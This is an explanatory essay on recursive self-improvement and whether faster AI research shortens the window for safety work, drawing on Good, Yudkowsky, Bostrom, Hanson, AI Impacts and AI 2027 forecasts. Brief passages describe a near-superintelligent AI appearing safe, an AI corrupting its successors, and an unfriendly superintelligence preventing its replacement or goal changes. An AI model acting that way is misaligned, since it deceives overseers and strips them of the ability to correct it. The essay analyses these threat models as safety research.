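# Whether faster AI research brings self-improving AI closer and shortens the time for safety work

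## What the argument says, and the ideas it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then give more help with the next ones. AI safety researchers, who try to keep powerful AI systems under control and acting as people intend, have worried about it for decades. Some of them argue that every advance in AI research brings self-improving AI closer and so leaves less time to make AI safe. The broadest version of the argument applies even to advances such as a better game-playing program.

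The process is already under way in a weak sense. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points to AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. Ord applies the term to all such cases, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it. Other writers reserve it for full automation. The argument about time concerns a threshold in between, where AI can do AI research well enough to change the pace of the field. Nobody has defined that threshold exactly, and AI may cross it gradually.

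Much of the dispute is about what sort of system brings the threshold nearer. A narrow AI does well in one or a few domains, such as a game, protein structure or code optimisation. A general AI can do most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. AI could reach the threshold before it becomes general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), allow for systems that steadily improve on AI research benchmarks but gain little in other economically valuable work.

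### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Research on today's AI brings nearer an AI that can do AI research.
2. From then on, AI progress becomes much faster.
3. Safety work needs time, and does not speed up as much.
4. What is unfinished when progress becomes fast is hard to finish later.

Conclusion: faster AI research leaves less time for safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on long-term AI safety, comes closest to stating all of this in what it calls the AI speedup thesis. MIRI expects AI that matches people in science and technology to cause a burst of unusually rapid AI progress, result from one, or both. It gives several reasons. Automating science and engineering can include automating AI work. If advanced AI is very hard to build, it may first require other technologies that themselves speed up progress. Insights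 may arrive in clusters, and if a cluster arrives late, a great deal of cheap computing power will already be available to use with it. Success attracts investment, especially in a race. Only the first of these reasons involves recursive self-improvement, so premise 2 could hold even if AI systems turned out to be mediocre AI researchers.

In support of premise 3, MIRI argues that people could hand safety work over to AI like other research, but that doing so safely before a comparable amount of capabilities work had been handed over would take a special effort. Ord adds that deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to understand and respond, which are slower than laboratory research, also lag behind. These are reasons to expect a gap, but they don't provide an estimate of its size.

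Warnings from Ord and MIRI support premise 4. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong goals might deliberately corrupt every later system, and that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm caused by moderately powerful systems. MIRI worries that systems close to superintelligence would have an incentive to appear safe. If so, safety work would seem less necessary at the stage when it mattered most.

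MIRI concluded that safety research should start early, which follows without premise 1. The case against faster AI research does need premise 1, which is weakest for narrow AI, since a better chess program may teach nobody anything about automating research. But MIRI's Nate Soares notes that in people, the faculties behind chemistry, economics and software engineering overlap heavily. If they overlap in machines too, an AI competent in one science may be close to competence in AI research. MIRI also warns that people often confuse expecting a speed-up with expecting it soon. Some reasons for expecting one, such as the difficulty of the problem, could equally mean that advanced AI is further off than many researchers think.

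### The safety window

Suppose that safety work needs 12 more years and the threshold is 15 years away. The work then finishes with three years to spare. If AI research runs 1.5 times as fast but safety work doesn't speed up, the threshold is only 10 years away and the work finishes two years too late.

The drop from 15 years to 10 depends on a strong form of premise 1, in which all of the remaining distance is research and all of it speeds up. If some of those years go into building chip factories and power stations, the threshold moves less. For example, if only nine of the 15 years speed up, they shrink to six, the threshold arrives in year 12, and safety work finishes just in time. The assumption that safety work still takes 12 years depends on premise 3. Faster AI research might also give safety researchers better tools and more realistic systems to study, though calendar time limits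 such gains to some extent. If their work went even 1.2 times as fast, it would take 10 years and again finish at the threshold. Finally, the two missing years are a disaster only if premises 2 and 4 hold. If progress stayed slow after the threshold, or if people could repair AI systems at leisure, researchers could do the last two years of work then.

So the safety window, the time in which safety work can still affect the outcome, includes time both before and after the threshold. The example counts only the time before, which is a reasonable simplification if the change that follows takes a few weeks but a serious mistake if it takes several years.

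The same action can shorten the time before the threshold and lengthen the change after it. Suppose the threshold is 15 years away, and a large stock of computing power sits idle because no one has good methods for using it. When the threshold is reached and someone puts that stock to use, the resulting jump lasts six months, so the whole window is 15.5 years. If companies instead find methods that use the stock now, the threshold might come after 13 years, but the change after it might take three years because no reserve is left to exploit. The window is then 16 years. Halting research while the chip factories keep running could have the opposite effect, delaying the threshold but speeding up the change after it. The figures are invented, and the effect may be small or absent in practice, but the example shows that a nearer threshold does not necessarily mean a shorter window.

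Both parts can also shrink together. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) expected that more computing power, other things equal, would make rapid self-improvement start sooner and raise its top speed. MIRI singles out the years in the window between the arrival of algorithms good enough to inform safety work and the moment that work has to be ready. One of those years is plausibly worth more than a year long before them, when researchers have to guess what the dangerous systems will look like.

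### Good's passage and its hidden premise

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good sketched a route to it that began with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, meaning progress far faster than any before it, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. The chapter also allows that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though Good thought it more likely than not that there was none. A selfish machine might also not want to design its own replacement,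 and Good's solution was to let it improve itself instead.

The famous version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage with this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but many later writers leave out the condition, which is the part that concerns safety. Good, who started this line of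 thought, also wanted such a machine built soon. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on its "early construction", which later writers also tend to omit.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularizing it, and plausibly with coining it, around 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* uses it to define a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself. It also has an early form of premise 3. Yudkowsky reasoned that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because its builders need less cleverness, but does not obviously make a safe AI easier to build, because safety depends on understanding. Yudkowsky thought the best outcome was a safe AI built soon after computers made one feasible, and did not conclude that anyone should hold AI back, since giving up the technology worldwide looked impossible.

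Good's "unquestionably" depends on an unstated premise. If every machine can design a better one, the machines keep improving, but they can do so at any pace. Suppose the first machine scores 100, its successor gains 10 points, the next one 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. If instead each round adds 10 points and takes two years, the scores rise in a straight line. For progress to accelerate, the gains have to grow or the rounds have to get shorter.

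In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates Good's idea from another that writers sometimes combine with it. In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent one. In a speed explosion, an argument Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, the designers run faster and faster. One round takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so without physical limits, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers also restates the argument for superintelligence as a series of steps, each "soon after" the last, but he allows "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect a long time for safety work.

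Others have found the same gap. J. S. Hall notes that an intelligence able to build its equal cannot necessarily improve itself without limit. According to the Alignment Forum's *Recursive self-improvement*, self-improvement may produce only linear gains unless the ability to improve also improves. Yudkowsky later took up the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which starts from Good's paragraph and asks how fast intelligence grows when it is used to make more intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's inference as logically invalid, because an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds back the loop. Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder by enough to matter remains an empirical question.

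### Takeoff, efficiency and a scale for capability

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Usage has shifted, so older texts can mislead. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* describes a "soft" takeoff as lasting years or decades, but in 2001 Yudkowsky described a slow takeoff as lasting "months or years" and a hard one as lasting "weeks or hours".

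An intelligence explosion is a takeoff that is driven by recursive self-improvement and keeps speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this; the mathematics describes a stretch of the growth curve before some limit applies. For most purposes, a more useful notion is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power.

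Developers can make AI more capable with more computing power or with better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how good the methods are by how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the cost of matching GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and they grant that a fuller account would also consider what models can do in practice and how the gains depend on scale. Efficiency is central to the argument because better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better methods, a loop that can continue without new chip factories.

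Capability itself is harder to measure. A single benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once the leading models score close to full marks, so the research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI says it estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same results, using models that have taken several tests to work out which tests are harder. The statistical method comes from education, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. As a model's ECI rises, its expected score on any one benchmark follows an S-shaped curve.

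The units are a convention. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. This does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more intelligent, and a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not represent the same gain in real ability as one at the top. This complicates the debate about acceleration, because progress that speeds up on one scale can be steady on another.

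### Four positions

Some, like Yudkowsky in 2001, expect a sudden threshold for self-improvement, and argue that each advance brings it nearer and that there will be little time for correction once it is crossed. Others base their case on the automation of AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects this automation to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Those who want faster progress today reply that steady progress uses up idle computing power and gives society practice with weaker systems, making the later change slower and safer. Sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad reject the prediction that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses human intelligence.

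## The case that each advance brings a sudden threshold nearer

People who hold the oldest position expect AI to reach a point after which it improves very fast, mostly through its own efforts. Eliezer Yudkowsky set this out in a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published as a book chapter in 2008. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon surveyed the arguments in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the position. All four wrote before large language models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text. Several of their predictions have since been tested against these systems.

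### The uranium pile

The central analogy comes from nuclear physics. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the outcome depended on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, a chain of fissions dies out, and if k is above 1, each generation of neutrons is larger than the last.

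Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. The team held the reaction back with rods that absorb neutrons, then pulled one rod out in stages. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each stage except the last, when it kept rising. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold.

The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from decaying fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946. Yudkowsky writes that if k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. This looks too fast, because doubling at that k takes about 1,155 generations and a generation in a graphite reactor lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. About one second is more likely. Even so, an increase of about 0.6 per cent in k would have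 made the reaction roughly a hundred times faster.

In AI, k corresponds to how much further improvement each improvement leads to. The pace also depends on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff needs a high k and short rounds, so he supposes that the AI rewrites its own code or rents more processors, without waiting for new chip factories. If every round needed a training run of several months, a k slightly above 1 would still produce growth, but people would have years to watch it.

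In this analogy, steady work might also give little warning of the threshold. Below it, each neutron that enters the pile leads to 1/(1−k) neutrons in total, counting itself: two if k is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. Someone who didn't know about k would see the count settle after each addition of bricks and might expect the same after the next few. MIRI similarly warns that highly capable AI may seem about as far off as ever until shortly before it arrives.

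But a physicist who knows the formula gets plenty of warning, because the neutron count climbs ever more steeply as k approaches 1. Fermi predicted the layer at which the pile would go critical. The danger therefore comes from a threshold combined with not knowing what to measure, and Yudkowsky claims that AI researchers are in this position. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. Good measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research would weaken this part of the case.

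Yudkowsky's 2013 paper uses the pile to sort opinions, not to prove that AI will behave the same way. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power, and a million machine copies of a great mathematician would achieve only a little more than one copy. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually takes over more of the work while people have some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

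### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom expressed the same question as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes.

Suppose an AI scores 100 on some scale and gains 50 points a year, reaching 200 after two years. The effort to improve it then doubles. If recalcitrance stays flat, the AI gains 100 points a year and reaches 400 in another two years. If recalcitrance also doubles, it cancels out the extra effort, so the AI still gains 50 points a year and takes four years to reach 400. Suppose the effort doubles again at 400. The AI then reaches 800 in two more years if recalcitrance is still flat, or in eight if it has doubled again. Its score grows exponentially in the first case but only linearly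 in the second, despite four times the original effort.

Effort might keep doubling in this way because of what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Until then, effort grows only as fast as people hire, spend and build tools, but afterward every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low around that time. For example, the last missing insight might arrive when plenty of computing power was already available, or the AI might quickly absorb the contents of the internet. If recalcitrance fell while effort rose, growth would be faster than exponential.

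Bostrom distinguished a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, from a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries, which he thought improbable. A three-year takeoff, slow in current usage, is moderate on this scale. In a fast takeoff people have no time to do anything new, so the outcome depends on what they prepared beforehand.

The formula clarifies what the two sides disagree about but can't settle it, because nobody can observe recalcitrance directly and Bostrom had only general reasons to think it would be low. Economists have since tried to estimate the returns to research, a similar quantity.

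### How every advance comes to count

If the takeoff lasts days, almost all of the time for safety work comes before the threshold. Bostrom added that people would probably get only one chance, since an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its goals. Safety work therefore has to be complete by a date nobody knows, and anything that brings that date forward leaves less time for the work.

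Better hardware most clearly brings the threshold nearer. In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that more computing power would help with safety, and in the chapter he denied it outright. He joked that every 18 months the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Better methods also bring the threshold nearer. Yudkowsky's nightmare was that mature techniques would combine into powerful AI but be useless for building safe AI, so safety researchers would have to redo three decades of work. On that view, a new method can add to the remaining safety work as well as reduce the time for it.

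Narrow systems are the hardest case for this argument. Yudkowsky listed several things that might set off rapid self-improvement: a basic breakthrough, a mixture of self-modifying programs, or somebody with money running existing algorithms on unprecedented amounts of computing power. He compared AI projects to cards that civilisation keeps turning over until one of them develops quickly. More research turns the cards over faster, and if nobody knows which piece is missing, nobody can be sure that a given narrow advance doesn't supply it.

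This argument shows that any given advance might bring the threshold nearer, but not that every advance does. Research that doesn't contribute to self-improvement would leave the threshold where it was. For most narrow systems, the expected loss of time for safety work could be tiny, and the argument gives no way to estimate it. Its proponents also did not mainly ask for slower research. Yudkowsky thought that a small group could speed up a desirable technology, whereas halting a dangerous one usually required everyone's agreement. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", in which work on safety outpaces work on capability.

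### The debate of 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson also expected enormous change. He calculated that once computers could run copies of human minds, the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year, instead of about every 15 years. But he expected the change to spread through the whole economy rather than start inside one project. He relied on the historical record, in which no more than three bursts of mutually reinforcing improvement had changed the world's growth rate.

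Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's model only added more workers. He thought larger or faster minds would add more than extra minds, and better-designed minds would add the most, since no number of chimpanzees can replace one human researcher. He also thought economic history was a poor guide to a world in which AI can redesign itself, because nobody in the past could redesign brains. Hanson considered this argument speculation without data.

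Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on which part of the past to learn from. Yudkowsky complained that everyone who argues from precedent picks a different one. Hanson chose farming and industry, for example, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the progress of computer chips. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky's own main evidence was a single precedent, the evolution of human beings.

### Apes and people

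A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved gradually, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the same book's website, treats this as evidence of at least one threshold in intelligence. Yudkowsky's chapter argued that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human, so an AI that improved steadily might seem hopeless for decades and then pass every living scientist almost at once.

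The 2013 paper also argues that improving brains did not become steeply harder as humans evolved. If it had, each step should have taken far longer than the one before, and other species should have nearly caught up in the meantime. Instead, the fossil record shows brain size growing at a steady or slightly rising pace. If natural selection, which cannot plan ahead, got steady gains, an AI that used its growing intelligence to improve itself should get accelerating ones.

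Yudkowsky considered the objection that selection for intelligence may have become far stronger as our ancestors began to compete using their brains, which would hide a rise in the difficulty of improving those brains. He answered that stronger selection can speed up evolution only so much, because complicated machinery evolves in sequence. A gene that helps only in the presence of another gene cannot spread until the other is common. But he conceded that stronger selection could explain all of the apparent acceleration in brain size. That leaves an argument for roughly constant difficulty, based on one lineage and crude measures such as skull volume.

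In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a more gradual takeoff, gave a different reply. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, because their survival depended very little on designing tools, doing science or passing on a growing culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once such abilities began to improve survival, the easy gains came quickly. AI developers, by contrast, constantly test for useful abilities and will pay for small improvements, so they should find the easy gains as they go along.

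This reply is strong where developers measure the ability in question. It would be weaker if they trained AI for one purpose, such as answering customers' questions, and neglected another, such as research judgement, because easy gains could then build up unnoticed. Such neglect is less likely for AI research itself, since, as Ord notes, the leading companies increasingly talk about having AI design its successors. The reply does not address Yudkowsky's argument about difficulty, which has to be judged by measurements of AI research.

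The Moon landing is also a flawed measure of the gap. People had modern brains for well over a hundred thousand years before they built a rocket, and what changed in between was mostly accumulated knowledge. AI systems get that knowledge from the start. The book's website therefore acknowledges that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, though it suggests others might, such as long-term memory.

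### Jumps in older technologies

The research group AI Impacts collected more cases from other technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, and measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The group counted jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything bigger as large, and called a jump robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

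*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies ten events that produced large, robust jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this share as a rough upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, a trend has about a 2 per cent chance of one in any given 20 years.

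So sudden jumps are real but rare, and anyone who expects one in AI needs a specific reason. Some of the ten cases suggest what that reason might be. Over a thousand years, chemical explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight. Nuclear weapons were then over 2,000 times as powerful as the best of them, which depended on newly discovered physics, a huge investment and a critical mass. The jump in transatlantic speed needed nothing so unusual. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they could not set an Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. They then crossed four times as fast as the fastest liners. AI research could have a similar threshold if an AI is of limited use until it can finish a whole project reliably. As with the aeroplane, though, people who tracked the underlying trends could see it coming.

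The two AI trends in the study were smooth. The best chess program was never more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, nor was AlexNet, the 2012 system that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images. But neither trend measured the ability to do research, and none of the study's 38 trends involved a technology that could take over improving itself. The study's threshold for counting a jump is also too high for this purpose, because three years of AI progress in a month would not have counted, yet it could leave safety researchers badly behind.

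Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and so less time for safety work.

### What large language models bore out

The school was right about how little developers would understand their systems. Yudkowsky warned in his chapter that people might build AI by combining algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the whole, which describes language models well. Soares's claim that the skills behind different sciences overlap has also held up, since the same models learned to write software, solve chemistry problems and discuss economics. One of the triggers on the 2013 list, a rich developer using far more computing power on algorithms that scale,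 is close to how companies made the models.

The theory fits recent progress less well, since AI systems have helped with AI research for several years and progress has neither stalled nor exploded. Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* predicted that a process good at improving other processes would either flatline or explode when turned on itself. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the chance of anything resembling progress at a human scale was "unbelievably low". The 2013 paper allowed for some minds that improved themselves steadily, but expected them to occupy a narrow border between the two outcomes. Yudkowsky can answer that the prediction concerned an AI working without outside help, while people still direct this research. That keeps the prediction consistent with progress so far, but makes it much less useful as a guide to the years when people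 and AI do the work together.

The theory was also wrong about the order of events. In the 2013 scenario, an AI first improves itself, then becomes clever enough to predict protein structures, and goes on to gain overwhelming power. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow system, largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020 without improving itself or becoming general. Making models larger did not cause a runaway either. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. That is a far larger increase than the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, though parameters and brain tissue are only loosely comparable. The growth required expensive chips and data centres, and several companies stayed close together instead of one pulling far ahead. These events are closer to what Hanson expected.

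Yudkowsky later acknowledged that neural networks had become capable and general much faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied. Progress that looks gradual on a graph can also feel sudden in practice. The book's website points out that AI became useful in new ways even though the length of the tasks it can complete has followed a roughly exponential curve, according to the research organisation METR, and the design behind modern language models was only a modest improvement on its rivals.

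None of this tests what would happen after Bostrom's crossover, but the position's best-known defenders now put less weight on a sudden takeoff. The website If Anyone Builds It still calls one decently likely. But its argument that superintelligence would be fatal requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, so the possibility of a threshold is now mainly a reason to act soon.

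## The case that automated AI research will speed itself up

A newer view is that AI will take over AI research task by task, so the field will speed up well before any machine surpasses people at everything. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less is one version of this view, but the more careful version comes from economic growth models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set it out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They stress that their argument requires only ordinary improvements in AI software that help produce the next ones, not a jump in what AI can do.

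### The loop, round by round

Good imagined people doing all the research until one machine surpassed them, after which the machine would do all of it. A post from the time of GPT-4 on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a more gradual process. Researchers first give a language model small jobs, such as fixing bugs, which makes the next model a little easier to build. That model can do harder tasks, so the researchers hand over more work, and the model after it arrives even sooner. This repeats until the models do all the research.

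Even a gradual handover of research to AI could end in a steep acceleration. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new model takes 12 months of research work and that AI instantly completes any task it takes over. When AI does a quarter of the work, the next model takes nine months. At half, it takes six months, at nine-tenths about five weeks, and at 99 per cent less than four days. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed of research, but the speed then rises without limit as AI takes over the last tenth. People who expect automated research to speed itself up are therefore not much troubled when early AI tools save researchers only a little time. But the example leaves out training, which takes months for a large model and doesn't get shorter just because researchers work faster.

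AI could speed up its own research by improving chips or software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because it gives much quicker feedback. A better chip has to wait years for factories, whereas a company can use a better model for research almost at once. Software here includes training methods, data, model design and the surrounding tools. Improving any of these lets a company run more copies of a model on its existing chips or train a more capable model on them. The extra copies or the more capable model then find further improvements.

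### Millions of copies

Human researchers take decades to raise and educate, and the leading companies employ only thousands of them. Once an AI can do the whole job, a company can run as many AI researchers as its chips can support.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many that would be. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing one figure by the other gives

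10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers.

Allowing for an error of about ten times in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. If the company reserved nine-tenths of that capacity for them, the central estimate would still be 2 million researchers.

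The automated workforce would grow from there. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and much of the drop comes from better software. Even at the current pace, Chan and colleagues expect the automated workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

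It is harder to say how much all these researchers would achieve. The paper suggests that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth of today's researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many would speed it up by a similar factor, let alone that several thousand times as many would. People are already working on the best ideas. Extra researchers may repeat one another's work, and they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

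### How quick and how large

Progress would then keep accelerating for as long as better software expanded the research effort faster than new ideas became harder to find. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if historical estimates of this balance held after full automation. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Under their assumptions, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine would take 17 months, compared with 40 at today's pace, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as now.

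Some of the calculation's simplifications understate the pace of progress, and others overstate it. It starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate boost from the millions of new researchers. But it also ignores limits on computing power, and a doubling every two weeks is hard to reconcile with training runs that can last three months or more. To keep up that pace, companies would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much faster.

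In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to allow for more of the uncertainty. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. This is a demanding standard because a "year of progress" here means a year at recent rates from better software and more computing power together, while the speed-up has to come from software alone.

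Their results depend mainly on three quantities. They assumed full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. They put the returns to research, meaning the percentage gain in efficiency from one per cent more research effort, between 0.4 and 3.6. If the returns are below 1, progress slows again after the initial boost. They also assumed software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. The ranges are largely informed guesses, so the percentages reflect the judgement of two well-informed people more than a measurement.

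Even so, the estimates describe a much slower takeoff than the older picture of one lasting hours or days. Three years of progress in ten months would be alarming for anyone who had planned on three years for safety work, but people would still have months to notice the change and respond.

### What remains of the older argument

The two positions agree that AI progress would become much faster once AI did the research, that safety work might not keep up, and that mistakes would be hard to correct afterwards. Both also depend on each round of improvement leading to enough further improvement.

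Chan and colleagues argue that protection might lag behind even if AI speeds up the design of viruses and vaccines alike, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. They also expect researchers who take less part in AI development to lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot its problems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculates that if a method for keeping AI under control retains 99.9 per cent of its accuracy from each generation to the next, about 95 per cent of the original accuracy remains after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, which is most plausible if the generations follow one another very quickly.

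In the newer position, an advance matters to the extent that it makes AI better at AI research or lets companies run more copies. A faster way to multiply matrices therefore counts, while a better chess program hardly does, though both are narrow advances. The position no longer includes a hidden threshold, a lone AI that rewrites its own code, or the idea that any advance might be the missing piece. The first premise of the argument therefore no longer covers every advance, but the narrower premise is easier to check because researchers can measure how much AI contributes to their work.

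If AI takes over research gradually, there will be a period before progress is at its fastest when safety researchers can study and use AI systems that already do part of the research. MIRI thought this kind of period was the most valuable for safety work, but it may be short.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known description of the loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the group. In the scenario, AI can do all of a leading company's coding by March 2027 and surpasses the best human AI researchers by August. By November it is far better than them at AI research, and by December it is generally superintelligent.

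Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but that their median dates were later than the story's. It suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they thought there was about a one in five chance of progress being at least that fast.

At first, AI progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company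 has an automated coder when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

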